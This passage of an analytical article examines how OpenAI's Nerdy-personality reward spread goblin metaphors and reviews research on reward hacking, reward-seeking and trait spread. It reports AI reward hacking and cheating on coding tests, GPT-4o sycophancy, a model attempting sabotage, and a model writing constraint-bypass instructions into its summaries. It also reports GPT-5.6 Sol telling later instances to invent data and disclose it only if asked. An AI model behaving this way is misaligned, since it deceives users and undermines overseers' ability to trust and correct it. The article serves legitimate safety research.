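The penalty applied only when there was no system prompt, but it also reduced mentions of goblins under other prompts by almost 90%. This is good evidence for the researchers' idea that habits spread from one prompt to another through a shared default persona. It also suggests that this spread can be avoided, at least in a small model.

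A rate of 4.5% would still be far too high for ChatGPT, where at most 1.3% of answers outside Nerdy mentioned goblins even before the fixes. But goblins were much harder to contain in the small models, because every training example included one. More awkwardly, the penalty preserves whatever the original model does, so it would also have preserved ChatGPT's use of creature words from before the Nerdy reward.

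Zhao and colleagues also tried the penalty in reinforcement learning, on the programming problems with the flawed grader. Cheating fell from 49.8% to 0.2%, even under the training prompt, and the share of correct solutions was 44.2%, close to the 45.4% reached without the penalty. The usual penalty, which keeps the model near its starting point under the training prompt, also stopped the cheating, but the share of correct solutions was only 40.7%, not far above the untrained model's 38.0%.

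They suspect that the method suppressed cheating everywhere because reinforcement learning can only reward what the model tries, and the penalty made it try cheating less often. Applying the method to the Nerdy training might therefore have reduced goblins even in Nerdy answers, along with the playfulness that OpenAI wanted, because both are unlike the default personality.

### Four ways to stop training from teaching goblins

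Bhalla and colleagues tested four other methods on the Llama model that they had deliberately taught to talk about goblins. They applied each one during preference training:

- **Token filtering** removes the goblin words from what the model learns and keeps the rest of the answer.
- **Reward shaping** subtracts points in proportion to how strongly an answer shows the trait, so the reward *r* becomes *r* − λ*s*, where *s* is the strength of the trait and λ sets the size of the deduction.
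- **Activation steering** pushes the model's internal activity toward goblins during training, so that training has little reason to teach the model to produce them by itself.
- **Inoculation prompting** adds an instruction that asks for goblins during training, so that the model connects the goblins with the instruction, which the developers remove afterward.

The researchers ran the same tests on cheerfulness, conflict avoidance, formality and overconfidence. The methods substantially reduced these unwanted traits, though the amount varied by trait and method. Token filtering was the least reliable method for the broad traits. Cheerful answers have no fixed vocabulary to delete, but they single out the goblin trait as one defined by particular words. OpenAI's decision to filter by word therefore suits the goblin trait better than it would suit a trait like flattery.

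Bhalla and colleagues had added the goblins to the data themselves, so deleting every altered example would only have restored the ordinary data, and they did not need to test that. OpenAI has no list of altered examples, so it has to search for the goblins.

Reward shaping might have made it possible to keep the Nerdy reward, by deducting points for creatures while still rewarding playfulness. But an experiment by Bhalla and colleagues suggests that it would be difficult to remove the creatures without changing anything else. They tried to stop preference training from increasing one formatting habit at a time, such as bold type or emojis. Reward shaping and token filtering worked best overall, with little loss of accuracy on standard tests, but suppressing one habit usually suppressed the others too. Detectors based on narrower features inside the model had fewer side effects but removed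 less of the targeted habit. A deduction for goblins might likewise have made Nerdy duller in general, or failed to reduce mentions of other creatures such as raccoons.

Inoculation prompting has a weaker record outside this test. In Zhao and colleagues' programming experiment, models trained with it still cheated in 23% to 45% of their answers, depending on the prompt. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) found that the method can leave the trait in the model, and users can bring it back by typing the training instruction.

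### Is deleting the words enough?

Filtering can leave part of a habit in place if the habit also comes from unfiltered data. Bhalla and colleagues used text patterns to filter a real preference dataset, removing examples that taught a model to write questionable fan fiction. Preference training still made the model somewhat more likely to write it. They then found a much larger group of similar stories in the supervised fine-tuning data, and they suspect that other, related preference examples amplified what the model had learned from those stories.

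OpenAI may have the same problem with goblins, because it reports filtering "training data" without saying whether that included preference data as well as fine-tuning examples. If it filtered only one, training on the other could still reinforce the habit.

A model might also pass on a liking for goblins through text that never mentions them. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed this kind of effect in *Subliminal Learning*. They told a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the numbers alone. The copy named the owl as its favorite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterward. Filtering the training data for the word "owl" could not have prevented this, because the data contained only numbers.

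The effect mostly disappeared when the two models came from different base models and so had different starting weights. Cloud and colleagues proved a result that helps explain this. If two models start with identical weights, one small training step on the first model's output moves the second toward the first, whatever the output is about. Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* but found it fragile, and rewording the prompts was usually enough to suppress it.

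OpenAI reuses its models' answers to train later models, so the effect is possible in principle. The company hasn't disclosed whether GPT-5.4 and its successors started from the same weights. The effect was also much more likely to appear in the owl experiment than in OpenAI's models, because the experiment's first model had a strong preference and wrote all of the second model's training data. The habit is much more likely to have spread through ordinary examples that mentioned goblins, which a word filter removes.

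### Was the fix superficial?

Soon after OpenAI's post, a forum commenter called the fix fairly superficial. The commenter thought the deeper problem was that OpenAI did not understand its own reinforcement learning well, and added that a superintelligent AI would not let its developers undo such a mistake. Another user replied that the episode could still help OpenAI learn that lesson later.

The criticism is justified for the Codex ban and the retirement of Nerdy, which changed prompts but not the models. It is less justified for the other two measures, which changed the reward and the training examples. If OpenAI is right about the cause, those were the right things to change, but OpenAI has not shown that changing them was enough.

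The commenter's deeper complaint is harder to answer, because OpenAI took several months to connect the goblins with the Nerdy personality, and removing one faulty reward doesn't prevent the next one. OpenAI says the investigation produced new tools for auditing models' behavior and fixing problems "at their root", but it doesn't describe the tools or name another problem found with them.

The audit of the Nerdy reward would be easy to repeat for any suspicious word, but someone has to suspect the word first. "Goblin" was in the first check only because a researcher had happened to notice it. Bhalla and colleagues' comparison of preferred and rejected answers, described earlier, doesn't require a list of suspicious words. But it predicted changes tied to particular kinds of prompt less well than general changes, with an R² of 0.58 rather than 0.9, partly because such prompts often made up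 about 0.1% of the data. A habit that a model learns under one optional personality is one of these harder-to-predict changes.

New verbal habits have also continued to reach users. Wu and colleagues describe a September 2026 note about GPT-6 Sol and Luna, in which OpenAI used side-by-side examples to show improvements in stock terminology and awkward phrasing. OpenAI was evidently still correcting its models' style five months after the goblin episode, though the note doesn't report how often any tic occurred.

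## What does the episode show about narrow training incentives?

OpenAI presents the goblins as an example of how "reward signals can shape model behavior in unexpected ways". This can happen through several kinds of failure, some more worrying than others.

| Failure | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A reward favors an unintended feature | The scores are higher for something that nobody meant to encourage | A score for nerdy style is higher when an answer mentions a goblin |
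| Reward hacking | The model gains score without doing the task properly | A grader counts phrases such as "grateful" in a thank-you note, so the model fills the note with them |
| Reward-seeking | The model acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards | A user asks for a random odd number, but the model sees signs of a grader that rewards even numbers and answers 4 |

The thank-you note comes from a set of test tasks used in *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026). The request for an odd number comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research. Højmark and colleagues point out that neither reward hacking nor reward-seeking implies the other. A model can learn to skip difficult software tests out of habit, without considering how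 anyone will score it, and a reward-seeker can behave well as long as it believes good behavior earns the reward.

The goblin habit requires only a reward that favors an unintended feature. In the example of the crashing program, training favors the correct answer that mentions a goblin, even if the model has no representation of a grader. The user still learns what is wrong with the loop, so the model has done its task.

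Calling the later goblins a mild form of reward hacking would mean applying the term to almost any cliché that once earned a good score. The argument for the label is that the Nerdy prompt asked for playfulness, and a stock goblin is an easy substitute for a joke.

Reward-seeking fits the evidence less well, because mentions of goblins also became more common without the Nerdy prompt, where the Nerdy reward never applied. A model that mentioned goblins to earn that reward would have had no reason to do so there, unless it was wrong about when the reward applied.

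### A test for reward-seeking

Højmark and colleagues developed a test that could help settle the question. They fine-tune two copies of a model on invented news articles, papers and textbooks. The documents for one copy describe graders that reward list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python, while another authority, such as the user, prefers ordinary loops. The documents for the other copy reverse the two preferences. The researchers then calculate

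grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader favors them − rate when the grader favors loops

If the copies use comprehensions in 70% and 30% of their answers, the gap is 40 points in the grader's favor. A model that followed the user's preference equally strongly would have a gap of −40, and one that followed neither preference would have a gap near zero. The grader's and user's preferences must conflict because a model that learned only the grader's preference might assume that users shared it.

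The researchers applied the test to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow as reinforcement learning went on, while the gaps between other authorities stayed near zero. In another test, a model had promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed for its task. The model's beliefs about what the grader rewarded affected whether it kept the promise far more in the late version than in the early one.

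This doesn't happen in every training run. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), vigji reported that the effect did not replicate on Olmo 3, an open model with public versions from before and after reinforcement learning.

OpenAI has not published a version of the test that uses creature words. OpenAI could teach one copy of GPT-5.4 that graders reward mentions of goblins and users dislike them, and teach another copy the reverse. If the model mentions goblins only out of habit, both copies should do so about equally often.

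### Flattery in GPT-4o

A year before the goblin post, OpenAI had a more serious problem with its rewards. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, released on 24 and 25 April 2025, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

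Suppose a user asks about a business plan with a serious flaw. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on user feedback, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. The table shows the weighted totals for these invented scores.

| Weight of user feedback | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| 30% | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| 40% | 0.64 | 0.72 |

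The honest answer scores highest until user feedback makes up about 29% of the total. A developer could test a change that gives feedback a weight of 20% and find that honest answers still score highest. Another change that adds 10 percentage points would then raise the weight to 30%, above the threshold, although that change might also look safe when tested alone.

Mentioning goblins did not make an answer less correct, so even a small weight on the Nerdy reward could favor them. OpenAI describes no reward that opposed goblins, whereas the primary signal at least opposed flattery.

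OpenAI's usual checks missed the flattery. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and launched the update anyway. By Sunday 27 April, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

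In both episodes, people noticed something the metrics had not detected, and OpenAI used a prompt as a quick fix. The flattery was much more dangerous because people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. It was also easier to undo, since one update had introduced it and the previous version was still available.

The GPT-4o case is good evidence that small changes to rewards can have unwanted effects, but it doesn't show a habit spreading from one mode to another. It is also less well documented than the Nerdy reward's role in spreading creature metaphors. OpenAI called its explanation of the GPT-4o case an early assessment and gave no figure for how much the flattery had increased.

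### When cheating spreads

Training can also change more than the behavior it rewards. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a model that had learned reward hacking in coding tasks also began to misbehave in other ways. According to the summary in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, they combined training on synthetic documents with reinforcement learning in coding environments that Anthropic used for its real models. The model attempted sabotage and cooperated with malicious actors, among other misconduct. Preventing the hacking, making safety training more varied, and inoculation prompting each stopped the misconduct.

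In both the GPT-5 models and Anthropic's model, behavior learned in one setting affected behavior in others. The goblin metaphors that appeared outside Nerdy mode were the same kind that training had rewarded inside it, whereas Anthropic's model learned to cheat on coding tasks and then did other harmful things.

A common explanation for why training on misbehavior in one area affects many others is that the model adopts a harmful persona. Writing about goblins suggests a whimsical persona at worst. Nerdy training might have made the models generally more whimsical, which would help explain why they also mentioned raccoons and pigeons, but OpenAI reports no sign that it made them dishonest.

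Even cheating doesn't always spread this far. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment*, Khursheed and colleagues trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, in coding environments that rewarded hacking. When the training used only reinforcement learning, the hacking did not lead to serious misconduct. The model's rate of hacking rose from 3% to 38% on one set of coding problems whose tests contradicted the task, but only slightly on another set of coding problems and on the tasks that include the thank-you note.

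Another experiment by Khursheed and colleagues is closer to the Nerdy training, because it rewarded a behavior under only one condition. The researchers rewarded the model for answering harmful requests rewritten as math problems, and penalized it for answering the same requests when they were in plain language. After 60 training steps, it gave harmful answers to 82% of new requests in math form, up from 8%. The rate also rose somewhat for requests rewritten as code, but barely changed for plain ones.

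OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but it doesn't report penalizing goblins when the prompt was absent. Such a penalty might have kept goblins mostly in Nerdy mode. The math experiment can't establish this because it had no version without a penalty, and because requests written as math problems are easy to distinguish from plain ones.

Khursheed and colleagues also tested whether a well-trained character protects a model against a bad reward. Before the harmful training, they trained some models to follow a written constitution that included a rule against helping anyone cause serious harm. After 60 steps of the harmful training, these models gave harmful answers to 60% of the math versions, compared with 82% for the ordinary model. After 120 steps, the rates were about the same, so in this experiment a broad set of principles delayed the effect of a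 narrow reward but did not prevent it.

### Rewarding good behavior

If unwanted behavior can spread from a narrow reward, good behavior might too. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026). They generated conversations in 12 fields, including law and engineering. Each called for one of 15 beneficial traits, such as truthfulness or openness to correction, and came with criteria for a good answer. In one, a user wants to publish a medical claim that the model had supported with a study nobody can find, and a good answer retracts the claim.

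The researchers replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with these conversations and compared the result with a model given the same amount of ordinary training. They also tried one version that used only the health conversations, and another that used conversations from all fields but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the beneficial traits.

| What the 5% contained | Tests | Better than ordinary training | Statistically significant gains |
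|---|---|---|---|
| Many fields, beneficial traits rewarded | 53 | 44 | 30 |
| Health only, beneficial behavior rewarded | 19 | 17 | 14 |
| Many fields, general helpfulness rewarded | 10 | Not given | 0 |

The model trained on many fields improved by an average of 9.1 percentage points across the 53 tests but got significantly worse on three. The result for health is more surprising because the tests covered unrelated behavior, such as cheating on code. On coding tasks that could not be solved honestly, the score for avoiding cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400.

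The version with the helpfulness reward separates the effect of the reward from the effect of the conversations. Rewarding beneficial traits produced significant gains on seven of the 10 tests, while rewarding general helpfulness produced none on the same tests. OpenAI's goblin investigation included no such comparison.

In both this study and the goblin case, the behavior of OpenAI models changed outside the conditions where a reward applied. But a trait such as truthfulness is useful in almost every task, so other rewards may reinforce it after it spreads. It is harder to explain the spread of goblins this way, because mentioning one is rarely useful in, for example, an answer about databases. Jagadeesh and colleagues also chose the traits and measured them throughout training, whereas OpenAI found the goblins by accident.

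The trained traits also persisted better when a prompt worked against them. When told to give bad medical advice, the ordinary model's average score on five health tests fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the score of the model trained on beneficial traits fell only from 0.455 to about 0.336. This persistence is useful for beneficial traits, but it would be a problem if it also applied to a trait that developers had rewarded by mistake.

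The results depend on the model. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated the experiment in December with open models and their own data. On GPT-OSS-20B, they reproduced the main results, including the improvement in fields absent from the training data. The effects were much weaker on the other models they tried, including Nemotron-3.5-Lightning-30B-A3B and Inkling-2-Small. They suspect that their synthetic data were not good enough to improve these models and that newer models had less room to improve.

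The second reason wouldn't apply to goblins, which had plenty of room to become more common. Still, the replication is a reason not to assume that the effects of any reward will spread equally far in any model. In the goblin experiments by Zhao and colleagues, the amount of spread also varied greatly with the training prompt.

### A harmless quirk or a warning?

The Decoder wrote in its headline that the goblins point to "a deeper problem in AI training". The forum commenter who called OpenAI's fix superficial thought the company did not understand its own reinforcement learning well. *OpenAI’s myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, an angry essay, criticizes the company more broadly, counting at least three separate, high-profile failures in how it trained its models to behave, starting with GPT-4o.

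OpenAI considers a single goblin metaphor harmless, but it argues that investigating strange behavior is an important research skill. The company says this investigation was worthwhile because it revealed the reward responsible and led to new auditing tools.

The goblins did little damage, as OpenAI says, but the same process could spread a harmful habit. If the Nerdy grader had given higher scores to confident answers instead of creature metaphors, training could have reinforced overconfidence in much the same way. Accuracy tests might have caught that problem sooner, since confident mistakes lower scores in a way that goblins don't. But OpenAI's tests of the GPT-4o update missed a habit that could harm people, which is a reason not to rely on tests to catch such problems.

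"Goblin" was also unusually easy to notice. In the earlier example of a tenfold rise without the Nerdy prompt, users would notice the change even though only 90 more answers per 100,000 mentioned goblins. If training raised the share of answers containing "perhaps" from 30% to 33%, that would add 3,000 answers per 100,000, but hardly any reader would notice. A slight tendency to agree with users could be just as hard to see. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI acknowledged that its evaluations would not catch everything and that real-world use helps it spot subtle changes in tone or style.

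OpenAI does find some duller habits, such as the filler words that its Codex instructions discourage. The number it misses is unknown and can't be estimated from the goblin episode, because that is a single case that people noticed.

The delay is weaker evidence that OpenAI doesn't understand its training. More than five months passed between the first count and the published explanation, but the second investigation began only after the release of GPT-5.4 and probably took less than two months. The earlier delay shows that OpenAI gave the problem a low priority. That was reasonable for a few mentions of goblins, but it allowed GPT-5.5 to start training before anyone had found the cause.

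The critics' wider concern has some support from OpenAI. *Not solved* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a September statement by the company that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. The statement accompanied reports of much more serious misbehavior than frequent mentions of goblins.

### Checks on modes, rewards and data

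Comparing answers by personality was the most useful step in OpenAI's investigation, and one of the simplest. A habit confined to a rarely used mode is hard to see in an overall average. Suppose a habit appears in 20% of Nerdy answers and nowhere else. Nerdy had 2.5% of ChatGPT's traffic, so a random sample of 200 answers would contain about five Nerdy answers and one example of the habit. A sample of 200 Nerdy answers would contain about 40 examples. Developers can compare the same number of answers from every mode before release, and repeat the comparison during training to see whether a habit is spreading.

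Developers can also audit each reward for features it was not meant to favor, as OpenAI did with creature words after the fact. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It might show how much of the increase in goblin mentions came from the Nerdy reward and how much from other rewards, but developers would still need to know which trait to measure.

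OpenAI has a method for finding unwanted habits without knowing in advance what they are. AI judges look through past ChatGPT conversations for places where the user's mood worsened, then consider whether something the model did could have caused it. OpenAI groups the results to find common problems. This method might have flagged the overfamiliar tone that users disliked in GPT-5.1. It would be much worse at finding habits that users enjoy, such as flattery or occasional mentions of goblins, so it can't replace an audit of the rewards.

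Reused training data need their own checks, and deleting bad examples may not be enough. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied traits that Google's Gemini had picked up through supervised fine-tuning, including confusion about dates and a willingness to blackmail people in a contrived test. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the example answers removed both traits, but deleting the prompts and their answers did not. They concluded that much of the behavior came from the model that had written the original examples, although they could not identify exactly which features of the data carried it.

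This supports OpenAI's claim that a habit passes from one model to the next through reused answers. It also suggests that, instead of filtering for creature words as it did, OpenAI could keep the prompts and have a model without the habit write new answers. Rewriting the answers may be unnecessary for a habit tied to particular words, but it would be worth trying if goblins still appeared after the filtering.

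OpenAI has since changed when it tells outsiders about misbehavior. Its *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September 2026, set out how the company would track, investigate and disclose such incidents. OpenAI also released six reports. It now intends to publish reports soon after it observes a problem, whether or not it has "fully explained or mitigated" the behavior (Pearl, 2026, *‘Be Transparent Only If Asked’*).

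One of the six reports describes an unreleased model that summarized its work so it could continue a long task later. In 27 summaries, it included instructions worded like attempts to bypass its own constraints. OpenAI saw no obvious way this could have earned more reward, but published the report anyway. In another case, during training, GPT-5.6 Sol told later instances of itself to invent missing data and be transparent about it "only if asked".

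OpenAI handled the goblin metaphors differently, publishing its count from November only in April, after it had an explanation. An earlier report would have let outsiders look for the pattern in other products and test possible causes while GPT-5.4 was in use. The new policy might not have required one, because it covers misalignment, which Constantin describes as failures to follow human values and safety goals, and a rise in the use of "goblin" would hardly have seemed like such a failure in November 2025.
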